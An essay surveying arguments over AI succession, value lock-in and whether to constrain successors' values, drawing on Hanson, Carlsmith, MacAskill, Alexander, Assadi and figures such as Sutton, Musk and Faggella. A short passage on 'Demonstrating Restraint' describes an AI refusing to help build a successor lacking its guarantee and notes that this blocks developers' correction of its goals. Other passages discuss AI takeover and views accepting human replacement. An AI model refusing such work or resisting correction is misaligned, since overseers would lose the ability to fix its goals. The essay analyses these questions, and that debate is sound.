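In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson (2025) summarises their case in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. Evolution shaped our ancestors' tastes, but it would have been very hard to predict from this that people would like sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Similarly, nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. Killing us would help it get most of the things it might want, and it probably wouldn't enjoy the result, since few possible minds feel joy.

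Hanson points out that selection and learning will change human descendants as well, so the same reasoning should apply to them. Suppose the creatures of the future are divided into a small "us" and a big "them". If the big group will be more powerful and nobody can predict what it will want, the reasoning implies that it will kill the small group and that neither will be happy. Few people believe this about their great-grandchildren, so Hanson thinks the reasoning must be faulty.

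But people have evidence about great-grandchildren that they lack about AIs. Thousands of generations have grown up in changing cultures, and they have kept laughing, loved their children and mostly not exterminated their parents. Someone can therefore reject the conclusion for humans and still take it seriously for a new kind of mind. Hanson answers the objection that human desires are less pliable than an AI's by saying that culture makes humans quite pliable too. A commenter under the reposted 2012 comment thinks the differences between human generations are hardly comparable to those between humans and AIs. Human generations have disagreed about which god to worship and which enemies to kill, but none has wanted to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware.

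Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster. He isn't sure why he should care about clock time rather than the pace of events as the creatures involved experience them. This is hard to reconcile with his 2012 comment that generations come into conflict because values change quickly compared with human lifespans, since people alive today live by clock time. In the third conversation that Lantz wrote up, Aaronson says people would accept a change of one per cent per generation even if it eventually led somewhere very strange. He finds an abrupt takeover much more worrying, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them.

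Falk Lieder, commenting on a copy of Hanson's post, disputes the claim that nobody could have predicted a taste for sucralose. He argues that an animal needs a quick test for nutritious food, and a quick test can check only a few features, so sooner or later something will pass without being nutritious. If failures like this are predictable, researchers may be able to predict and prevent similar ones in AI. Erich Grunewald replied that the theory doesn't explain peacocks' tails, or why humans took up chess, philosophy and monasticism. Lieder is probably right that researchers can predict the general kind of failure, but they would often need to know the details to prevent one.

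Hanson also doubts that people's influence over AIs is limited to the start. There might be a long period in which people watch how AIs behave and reward the behavior they like. Another commenter supports this by quoting the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders made most dogs friendly by controlling which ones reproduced, and companies still decide which AIs to develop and release. The comparison is reassuring only while people keep that control, but Hanson wants AIs eventually to choose for themselves what they become.

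Hanson's comparison of AIs with human descendants is stronger over very long periods. A million years from now, biological descendants may have redesigned their brains and removed whatever keeps human values in place today. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn about machines that people alive now might build, and on that shorter timescale human descendants are far more predictable than AIs.

### Why Hanson fears cultural drift

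In recent years Hanson has also warned that modern culture is going badly wrong, which is surprising given how relaxed he is about changing values. One listener summarised a talk of his in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, and set out the steps clearly but became confused about why Hanson considers drift a problem.

Hanson objects to change without selection. In *Our Big Oops* he compares culture to a car on a winding road. The driver can stay on the road if the car is slow enough, the view is clear and the steering responds quickly. Cultures remain adaptive if there are many of them, if harmful ones fail quickly, and if neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too fast.

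Hanson told Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* that conditions were good in 1700. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. These cultures tried hard not to change, and neighbours would soon absorb any that adopted a harmful marriage custom. Since then, governments have merged the peasants into nations, and elites everywhere have come to share one culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die out. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

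Hanson worries about norms that nobody can change alone. He exempts technology and business practice, because one firm can try something new and either prosper or go bankrupt. One of his examples is the market in human organs, which he says only Iran allows. Other countries could copy Iran if it did spectacularly well, but selection has little effect when countries' policies vary so little.

Hanson thinks falling fertility is the most plausible sign of drift. The world average was about five children per woman in the early 1960s and is now just over two. He expects the population to shrink and innovation to stop. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he estimates that the world will make a little over half a century's worth of progress, at earlier rates, before then. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every 20 years, would then take over within a few centuries.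 At that rate, 400,000 Amish would become 13 billion in 300 years, although that growth would require a lot of farmland.

Ivan questions this forecast in his follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. The United Nations projects that the population will peak around 2080 and then decline slowly. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson uses to predict the end of innovation, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, a leading scholar of cultural evolution, thinks scientific institutions have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. Ivan also suspects that the reasoning is circular, because people want to save parts of their culture from natural selection, but by Hanson's account that wish is what endangers the culture.

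Hanson's vocabulary causes some of the confusion. *Machine Culture* gives "drift" as an example of a process that changes culture without selection, but Hanson uses the word both for random wandering and for the predictable slide back towards human nature. His use of "adaptive" is even less clear. A reader of *AI is Acceleration* pointed out that modern culture replaced the peasant cultures, so modern culture was the adaptive one if the test is how far a culture spreads. Hanson could answer that two centuries of success don't count for much if people in that culture then stop having children. But in that case nobody can be sure a culture is adaptive until long afterwards.

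Still, Hanson's two positions are consistent. He will accept descendants with very strange values if their way of life can sustain itself, but he objects to changes that would leave no descendants.

### Market competition among AIs

Hanson has wavered over whether AI would help with cultural drift. In *Our Eight Great Contests* he says that AIs able to replace humans in most jobs would probably still suffer from it. He is a bit more optimistic in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, provided that human-level AIs or ems arrive before civilisation declines.

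Hanson's argument starts from the low cost of copying digital minds. If their owners can copy them faster than the economy grows, competition will push the minds' wages down to the cost of running them. A group of digital minds with wasteful norms would then fail, as badly run peasant villages once did. *AI is Acceleration* (2026) adds that market competition has already kept working life adaptive, while people have spent their growing wealth on shielding love, friendship, parenting and government from it. AIs on subsistence wages would have no such wealth, so selection could act on their whole culture. Hanson also thinks that people who would never let companies run their own lives may be willing to let them run the lives of AIs.

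Hanson thinks people could block this remedy by loving or hating AIs too much. If they loved AIs, they might give them legal protection from the market, and if they hated and feared them, they might force them to keep human values, which would tie them to a culture that is itself drifting. He counts this as a neglected cost of AI safety efforts. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he goes beyond permitting AI successors and comes close to endorsing them, concluding that if digital minds might solve the problem, "that seems a reason to prefer them."

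But the remedy would make only AI culture adaptive. Human culture could go on drifting, and human wages would fall too, since Hanson expects AI subsistence wages to be well below what a human needs to live. One reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Another commented that modern capitalist societies have much lower birth rates, which makes capitalism an odd remedy for a problem whose main symptom is low fertility.

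AIs might also lack variety. Hanson admits that easy communication would push digital minds towards a single world culture, though he expects the transition from humans to AIs to create some differences. If millions of AIs were copies of a few models, they might vary less than the peasants of a single province did in 1700.

In *The End of Culture*, Hanson proposes a different solution, replacing accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering. *Our Eight Great Contests* gives an example in which a large group adopts a measurable sacred goal, such as the date by which a million people live in space, and pursues it through a system like futarchy, in which betting markets help choose policies. This comes close to the kind of control over descendants that Hanson distrusts when AI safety researchers propose it. Even if he replied that he would steer only towards survival and leave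 the rest open, the goal of a million people living in space would still prescribe part of how our descendants should live.

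## Whether we may constrain the values of future beings

Any goal that people adopt for their descendants, even a hopeful one such as settling space, limits people who had no say in it. In his 2012 comment, Hanson described people who would go much further as "value totalitarians", by analogy with governments that control every institution to prevent political change. They would control everything that affects values, and would hold back growth until they were sure of that control. Hanson was wary of the idea but admitted that people should consider it among their options.

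He was describing Muehlhauser and Salamon, who would probably reject the label. They wanted developers to work out how to give an AI stable and desirable goals before anyone built a powerful one. Whether that is tyranny or ordinary prudence depends partly on the kind of influence involved.

### Upbringing, creation, alteration and lock-in

Parents influence a child who already exists and can argue back. Hanson notes that parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, and that people are revolted when a child is indoctrinated so thoroughly that she can't question what she was taught. An ordinary upbringing doesn't constrain a child in this way, because she can grow up and reject it.

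Choosing which kind of being to create differs from this because nobody exists yet whose values the choice could override. A company that picks one of two designs for an AI decides who will exist. Such choices raise what philosophers call the non-identity problem. If another choice would have produced somebody else, the being who comes to exist can hardly complain that it is worse off, provided its life is worth living.

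Altering a being that already has preferences is easier to condemn than creating one with preferences we chose. If kidnappers drug a woman into loving them, they have wronged her, even if she is content afterwards. For AI, the distinction between creating and altering is unclear. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote to his essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that current training doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch and raises more serious worries about brainwashing. Developers train a model in many rounds, so if it has preferences halfway through, the later rounds alter them.

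Lock-in concerns the whole future, and it can leave more than one set of values possible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill also applies the term when powerful actors become very unlikely ever to adopt values outside a much smaller range than was possible before. If all parents designed their children to hold one creed and pass it on unchanged, they would lock it in. But a designer can choose a successor's starting values and leave the successor free to revise them, so someone can approve of choosing which beings to create and still oppose lock-in.

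### Fairness

Hanson's first argument is that constraining future beings would be unfair. In Lantz's paraphrase of the debate with Grace, Hanson says that parents raise children to be like them but let them choose some things for themselves, and he asks why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we do. He adds that our ancestors took the risk that we would forget what they cared about. He asks Grace to imagine that people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like. She points out that the engineers of 1960 did build the computers they wanted. Hanson agrees, but says that they didn't bind later engineers or spend 20 years thinking before they built anything.

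Grace's point limits what the example can prove. The engineers chose what to create and left their successors free to create something else. The example counts against lock-in, but it gives developers no reason to be indifferent to what the first powerful AIs value.

The fairness argument also assumes that we chose what to become, which fits badly with Hanson's own view that attitudes mostly follow circumstances. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, gives an older example of unchosen change in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though probably very few people would have chosen that for humanity. If our successors acquire their values in the same way,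 they will not have chosen them either, even if we remove every constraint.

Hanson tells us not to fix the values of our successors. If this is a matter of fairness, because each generation may choose what it becomes, then our successors must not fix the values of later beings either. His principle therefore supports at least one limit on what successors may do.

### Ignorance

The philosopher David Roden argues that we can't judge later forms of life in advance. In his book *Posthuman Life* and an earlier essay, he starts by claiming that technology could alter the descendants of present-day humans, among whom he counts AIs and uploaded minds, so much that they are no longer human. In his view, humans and their tools now form a single network, which includes cities, livestock and toothbrushes, and no part of it can survive for long alone. He uses "disconnection" to mean that some part becomes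 able to leave the network and live independently, and he calls beings that do this posthuman.

Future beings might be extremely strange. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) considers minds that think together without language, and swarms that have experiences but no sense of self. In human ethics, we usually ask whether a life goes well or badly for the one who lives it, but such a swarm might be unable to experience itself as having a life.

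This leads to what Roden calls the posthuman impasse. Our technology could produce such beings, so we seem obliged to assess whether that would be good, but we may be unable to. Considering only the effects on humans would be irresponsible.

Roden responds by denying that posthumans must be incomprehensible in principle. He thinks a disconnection would be emergent, meaning that nobody could work out its morally important features from the starting conditions and people could learn them only by letting the process run. He concludes that since we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we have an interest in making or becoming them. In a 2011 abstract, he made the stronger claim that anything short of a commitment to engineering posthumans "involves an uninformed rejection" of their value.

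One objection is that it would be safer not to find out. Roden replies that a precautionary rule strict enough to forbid every technology with uncertain long-run effects would forbid almost everything, including giving up technology. A more reasonable rule would require some evidence of danger first, and he thinks such evidence won't exist until a disconnection is close. Similarly, nobody reading George Boole's work on logic in the nineteenth century could have predicted the computer industry. A review of *Posthuman Life* adds that precaution requires control over technology that people may not have.

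But an interest in knowing something is only one interest among many. Engineers want to know how much weight a bridge can carry, but they don't find out by filling it with heavy traffic. Roden accepts that some disconnections could quickly kill every human, which would leave no human to make the evaluation. If we became posthuman, we would judge by posthuman standards, and our approval might only reflect the change in us.

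Roden's account also allows for caution. He says disconnection may happen by degrees, and that some beings might think in both human and posthuman ways. If so, people could learn from partial and reversible cases before going further. If posthuman value is unknowable beforehand, that undermines the claim that creating posthumans would be good as much as the claim that it would be bad.

A more persuasive argument from ignorance is that our own values may have flaws we can't see. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine AI trained on the values of the 1960s, whose defects many people at the time couldn't see. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that any list of values people write down will leave out something they later recognise as important, possibly the suffering of digital minds. This is a strong reason not to make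 today's values permanent. But it assumes that later people would be correcting a mistake, and someone who is neutral about successors' values can't call any change in values a correction, even the one that led to the abolition of slavery.

### The cost of control

Hanson's third argument against controlling the values of future beings is that somebody would need power over the whole world to do it. One careful laboratory can't determine the values of the future if others build whatever they like. In 2012 he pointed out that either every team would have to agree on approved values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop the rest.

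Robin Hanson thinks a world with that much power would use it to prevent change. On Overcoming Bias in 2023, he wrote that people would probably have voted against most of the changes in history if they had understood what was coming, and that progress owes a good deal to their ignorance. He says the public saw a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly fifty years ago and basically rejected it. If AI makes the future vivid again, people may stop the change it would bring, and then the next big one.

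The greatest loss would be in space. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson considers why none of the universe's roughly 10²⁴ planets seems to have produced a civilisation visible from far away, and what might stop ours from becoming one. He sees four long-run outcomes:

- Free expeditions settle other stars, and their descendants become varied enough for healthy cultural evolution to resume.
- A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years for which the Earth can still support advanced life.
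- Expeditions leave, but the government on Earth constrains them permanently.
- A stable world government prevents them from leaving.

He considers the last of these the biggest remaining obstacle, because once innovation had ended, a government that controlled the Earth would only need to keep things as they were. It would also have a motive to prevent colonization, since colonists would be hard to supervise and their powerful descendants might come back and contest control of the Earth.

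In the debate with Grace, he says the alternatives are filling the nearest million galaxies over the next billion years or staying in the solar system and slowly decaying. He prefers filling the galaxies, though he expects their inhabitants to have very strange values.

The loss would be that large only if the government lasted. One commenter notes that Hanson gives civilisation half a billion years to recover from a catastrophe, so by the same standard a restrictive government would also have to survive for half a billion years. No human institution has lasted even 5,000 years. The argument also depends on Hanson's view that governing distant colonies would be "crazy hard". If AI made it easy, a controlling government could let people leave, which would reduce the danger of confinement but allow the government's values to spread across the galaxy.

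Mowshowitz largely agrees that global governance would be perilous, but would accept it if the alternative were an AI that destroyed everything good. The size of the loss doesn't settle the matter for him, because he doubts that galaxies full of such an AI's projects would be worth having.

### Carlsmith and the Greeks

Carlsmith sees Hanson's predictions, if they are right, as a reason to seek more control over our descendants. In his Quillette essay, Hanson describes AIs that are fully aligned with human wishes as "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled", but Carlsmith denies that such control has to be brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Carlsmith argues that this doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never exists.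 The reader who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment similarly argued that if a developer's choice of a friendly AI design counts as brainwashing, so does the choice of an unfriendly one, and that a developer who picks without looking has still made a choice.

This works well for creating beings, but less well for altering existing ones. If Sally already existed and had friends and plans, rewriting her would need a much stronger justification, such as stopping her from killing people.

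Hanson's supporters can answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't replace us with people more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that nearly any being is glad to have the values it has. If we created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered, but their gladness would give us no reason to create them.

He thinks the better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they hadn't controlled us. If argument could have turned Aristotle against slavery, making slavery permanent would have been a mistake by his own standards. The lesson would be to leave our successors free to make such discoveries.

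Hanson's account suggests that Aristotle would have understood every argument for abolishing slavery and still been horrified. If so, Aristotle had a reason by his own standards to prevent abolition, yet Hanson wants us to copy the Greeks' restraint.

The Greeks also disagreed among themselves. Many Greek slaves would have believed that their own enslavement was wrong without any philosophical argument. If anyone in Athens could have locked in values, it would probably have been the slave owners. This is a better reason to fear lock-in than our gladness that this didn't happen, because it concerns people who were alive at the time and whom the powerful ignored.

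Hanson could still defend fairness as a rule between generations. Someone who didn't know whether she would be born in 400 BC or AD 4000 might want every generation to leave the next some freedom. But she would surely make an exception for beings who wanted to cause suffering, and that exception would limit successors' values.

Carlsmith doesn't think he has resolved the worry about control. He asks whether a person who diverts the boulder is playing God, or Stalin. In a 2024 lecture, he adds that the usual argument for controlling AI could also apply between humans. On that argument, two sets of values may lead to the same ordinary choices but to enormously different outcomes when very powerful beings pursue them to the limit. If so, a superintelligent version of you might want a very different universe from a superintelligent version of your mother. Each person would then have a reason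 to want control for herself, and a group that set out to protect "human values" could end up fighting over whose values to protect.

### Alexander on competition

Leaving the future alone has its own dangers. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how competition can make everybody give up something they value. He calls this kind of competition Moloch, after a god to whom people sacrificed children.

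In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would make $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each makes $700. If one farmer switches his filter off, he makes $999 and everyone else drops to $699. Any farmer who switches off gains $299, no matter how many others already have, but once all of them have done so, each makes nothing.

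Similar pressure can act on values. On a crowded island, rats that spent time on art would lose out to rats that spent it finding food and breeding. Alexander fears that competition among advanced technologies could eventually remove whatever doesn't help anyone win, including art, love and perhaps consciousness. Carlsmith gives the general reason in his lecture: power wins competitions, so a competitor who trades some goodness for more power is more likely to win.

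Alexander proposes a "Gardener", a single being that pursues human values and is strong enough to stop the competition. He rejects ordinary authoritarian rule because he thinks it would lose to unconstrained societies elsewhere. The Gardener would therefore need to have no serious rivals. Nobody could then correct it by force, so its makers would have to get its values right from the start.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the results improve a great deal if they are only 95 per cent selfish. That is plausible for fishermen who know one another. But a little unselfishness would help less over many generations if completely selfish people kept outcompeting those who had it.

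Hanson replies in *Earth A Status Report* that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust remedy for systems that rot or destroy themselves. A world government would have no competitor to replace it when it decayed. He also doubts that competition makes everything alike. He told Mowshowitz that the Earth has millions of species, though someone reasoning from first principles might expect a single best organism to float on the sea and absorb all the sunlight. Mowshowitz answered that variety falls sharply wherever humans optimise hard. A wheat field is an example. Even where variety survives, as it does among parasites, it may not include what people care about.

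### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He doesn't define such a future as bad. Digital minds might become keener on their work as their owners copied the most productive ones, and might lose any trait that didn't help them produce more. Settlers in space might come to care about little except further settlement.

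He identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong coordination between states could do the same without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals, as hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could until farmers had ships that could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, then

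P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi leaves the numbers to the reader. Someone who put them at 70, 70 and 60 per cent would get a minimum of about 29 per cent. To bring the minimum below 1 per cent, she could put each at 20 per cent, which means being 80 per cent confident at every step that the safeguard will appear. (These figures leave out the chance that humans go extinct, or lose control to AI, first.)

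The argument is weakest where it assumes the outcome is inevitable. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than coal, apparently at some economic cost, and competition hasn't forced them to stop. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary, because it depends on societies being rich enough to afford inefficient choices and on technology changing too fast for selection to catch up. If growth and invention eventually end, selection will have time to catch up.

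He is cautious about remedies, though. A world government could become a tyranny, and it could stagnate without risk to itself because there would be no freer country to compare it with or to overtake it. He suggests that coordination between states may be more promising.

### How lock-in could happen

MacAskill thinks advanced AI may soon let people lock in values for a very long time. In one example, a dominant government trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution. The government gives the AI authority over all police and military machines, and stores copies of it in many places. As working versions learn and change, officials load the original to check that the new versions still have the same goals. He compares loading the original to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle a dispute about the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme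 Court.

Rulers might design subjects who sincerely loved the regime, and would then hardly need surveillance. Well-meaning parents could do similar damage. If moral progress depends on young people growing up to disagree with their elders, a society that designed agreeable children might end it. Individuals could also alter themselves. A believer, for example, might make his faith immune to evidence.

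Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years might use that time to secure its power for the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure it for 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Constraining the values of future AIs would be technically difficult. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers an AI that refuses to help build a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee, which would then pass to each later system. Developers can't yet steer one system reliably, and steering a long series would presumably be harder. Such a guarantee would also suppress developers' ability to correct a system's goals, which is a safeguard against accidents. Anyone who mastered the method could use it to preserve bad principles as easily as good ones.

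If MacAskill is right about what will be possible, refusing to constrain successors won't keep the future open. The first successor to win a decisive advantage could lock in its own values. People who want later beings to choose for themselves would have to accept some constraint to prevent that.

### Keeping options open

Some positions try to prevent lock-in without leaving everything to competition. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards a very good future even if it doesn't yet know what that future would be. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. His suggestions include preventing autocracy, making commitments explicitly temporary and slowing the most rapid phase of AI progress.

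A society can keep some options open only by closing others. If star systems are easy to defend, for example, a finders-keepers rule could give whoever launched first a permanent hold on them. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take no more than minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. A society that wanted to postpone the allocation would need the power to stop anyone from launching, which is the kind of power Hanson fears.

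Carlsmith favours leaving room for moral progress, but would let values change only in ways we would endorse if we thought about them carefully. This would have allowed Aristotle's successors to abolish slavery, but would rule out changes that happen merely because they help somebody win.

It is hard to decide what counts as reflection. Assadi notes that there may be several reasonable ways to idealise a person's values, with different results, and that people who start from different values may never converge. Reflection may also fail to change a preference that a person wants to keep. Someone who wants to obey a religious teacher, and wants to go on wanting it, could reflect for a century without changing her mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that persuasive AI systems might come to determine almost everything people believe, and a society could mistake those beliefs for the result of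 its own reflection.

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a short period of reflection could lead to a longer one, just as a brief hold on power can become permanent. A world that agreed to keep its options open for ten years might use that time to arrange another twenty. But somebody would have to enforce the first ten years, and could use them to become impossible to remove.

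## Which successors would be acceptable, and to whom

A government that put off any irreversible choice about humanity's successors for ten years would still have to decide eventually which ones to allow. A company about to release a powerful enough AI would face the same decision with less time. People who accept the replacement of humanity have proposed very different tests for a successor, and some have proposed none. A successor that grew fast but felt nothing, for example, could pass one test and fail another.

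### What each person asks for

Nick Land asks the least of a successor, since he set no conditions on what comes after humans. In 1994 he predicted that nothing human makes it out of the near future. If Lê is right that Land finds this prospect joyous, then Land also endorses it.

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" he urged people to embrace succession and prepare for it. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that it is inevitable:

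1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or to people augmented by AI. The fourth step of his argument is the weakest, since the smartest people seldom rule. The physicists who built the atomic bomb didn't get to decide how their governments used it. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the gap between both of them and a chimpanzee, and humans do decide what happens to chimpanzees. His conclusion is also broad enough to hold even if everyone alive today survived with a computer in their head.

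Sutton predicts succession by AI and also thinks people should be proud of starting it. He described the universe as passing from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to designed beings. Web Directions' *Richard Sutton* summarises his view as a "potentially positive" transition from replicated to designed entities. Patel objected that nobody would hand the Nazis the future just because they were human. Sutton accepted that some outcomes would be bad. He compared giving AIs good values to educating children, which parents manage without agreeing on a universal morality.

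That autumn The Wall Street Journal asked Sutton whether it would be fine if AIs wiped out humanity. He answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that human extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He did not define "best".

Google co-founder Larry Page seems to hold a similar view, though the evidence is second-hand. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* that Page considered digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people left digital minds free. If this account is accurate, Page's endorsement of digital successors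 rests on an optimistic forecast.

The e/acc founders require only growth from a successor. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), they look forward to "greater and smarter civilizations." They predict and endorse the rise of higher intelligence, and do not say that humans must survive.

In Vox, Sigal Samuel attributes a harsher view to Guillaume Verdon, that people should develop advanced AI as fast as possible, in her words "even at the expense of humanity". But the line she quotes from him, about having no allegiance to the biological substrate, expresses indifference to what minds are made of. Someone could be indifferent to that and still hope that humans survive alongside machines.

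Musk's tone has changed. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted his hope that "we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He was replying to a user who had noted that he was already using the term "SI" in 2014.

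Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) collects some reactions to Elon Musk's post. The AI critic Gary Marcus took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) interprets it as a plan for AI that "tramples us all" on its way to colonising the universe. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk has continued to warn about AI safety.

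The post endorses machine succession and leaves human survival out of its definition of success, but it doesn't call for anyone's death. In February 2026, Musk had told Patel that humans would eventually have less than 1 per cent of all intelligence and couldn't expect to be in charge. He called himself "very pro-human" and wanted humans to be "along for the ride". He also said it would be good for intelligence to continue into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence and consciousness. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) concludes that Musk will be okay with succession as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That is a fair reading of the least he would accept, although the October post didn't mention consciousness. He would prefer humans to survive, but seems prepared to count the project a success if they don't.

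Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would accept fewer successors. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He says it must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, an open-ended ability to develop new powers and new kinds of experience. He endorses replacement by a successor with both traits, so he has reason to oppose one that lacks either.

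In September 2025 Faggella organised a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there too. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether something else might carry it further. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Nearly any current chatbot would already count as an acceptable successor by that standard, since it has also learned from human text.

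Hanson has two conditions for an acceptable successor. The first is that it must be adaptive, because he worries about cultural drift. Faggella titled their interview on his podcast The Trajectory "A Successor Must be Adaptive" (*Robin Hanson*). Hanson added a condition about welfare in a 2026 podcast interview with Geoff Nielsen (*Robin Hanson*). He doesn't much mind whether the future shares his values, and mainly wants civilisation to get big, but he thinks its members should be about "as content or happy, or find the lives meaningful as most humans ever did".

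Hanson says it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humans, although the interview's headline describes the end of humanity as "OK". He hopes that shared laws and property rights will prevent such killing. He expects AI descendants to see themselves as human, whether or not people today would agree. He also tells listeners that they should be sad if their descendants threw away democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, and should want the future to inherit from them. His welfare condition does not require this much attachment to present values. He predicts replacement, considers it permissible, and endorses the large, contented civilisation that might follow.

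The investor Peter Thiel is often grouped with these people because of an interview in June 2025. Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) reproduces the exchange. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes", and added that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems". He then talked about overcoming death through technology.

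Heer concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species. The pause is certainly odd, but Thiel makes human survival a condition in his answer. He may be willing to stretch the word "human" to cover people with immortal, heavily altered bodies, but that does not amount to accepting extinction.

### Four hard cases

The table below applies each person's stated conditions to four futures that begin after humans have died out. It leaves out conditions they would probably add if asked. Sutton and Page have said too little to be included. Thiel would reject all four futures, as would anyone else who insists on human survival.

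| | An expanding paperclip-maker | An economy with no conscious beings | A thriving population that suffers | Endless copies of one contented mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The e/acc founders | Accept while it grows | Accept | Accept | Accept if the copies can adapt |
| Musk | Reject | Unclear | Accept | Reject |
| Faggella | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject unless the mind keeps developing |
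| Hanson | Depends on the workers | Reject | Reject | Accept if the copies can adapt |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the example of a machine that turns first the Earth and then everything else it can reach into paperclips and the factories that make them. Until it runs out of matter, it does what the e/acc founders admire by improving itself, capturing energy on an ever larger scale and expanding into space. The founders could object that paperclips have no utility, but they do have utility for the machine.

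Land doubts that such a clever machine would keep such a stupid goal, but if one did, he sets no condition that would rule it out. Faggella can reject it because its purpose never develops. Musk would presumably find it boring, since he told Patel that Mars is less interesting than Earth because Mars is a bunch of rocks.

Hanson's verdict depends on who works in the paperclip factories. If the workers are a trillion small minds that love making paperclips and find it as meaningful as most people have found farming, this meets the welfare condition. Many readers will still feel that something has gone badly wrong. Hanson could reply that a medieval monk would feel the same about an office full of insurance clerks.

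In the second case, from Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution", a society has technology far beyond ours but nobody in it whose welfare matters. He later called it a Disneyland without children. The e/acc founders would dislike this outcome, but they rely on it not happening and have no rule against it. Hanson would have to reject it if contentment means feeling content. Musk told Patel that understanding the universe takes intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so he may not believe that intelligence can exist without consciousness.

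In the third case, the successors multiply, invent and explore while living in near-constant dread. Growth and adaptiveness don't rule this out, because fear can strongly motivate both. Faggella's two traits don't either, since these beings are conscious and keep developing. He speaks of "experiences of bliss" and of moral value, so he would surely object, but he would need a third condition to do so. Musk has the same problem. He said he wanted to maximise "the scope and scale of consciousness", and adding a trillion minds in agony would greatly increase its scale.

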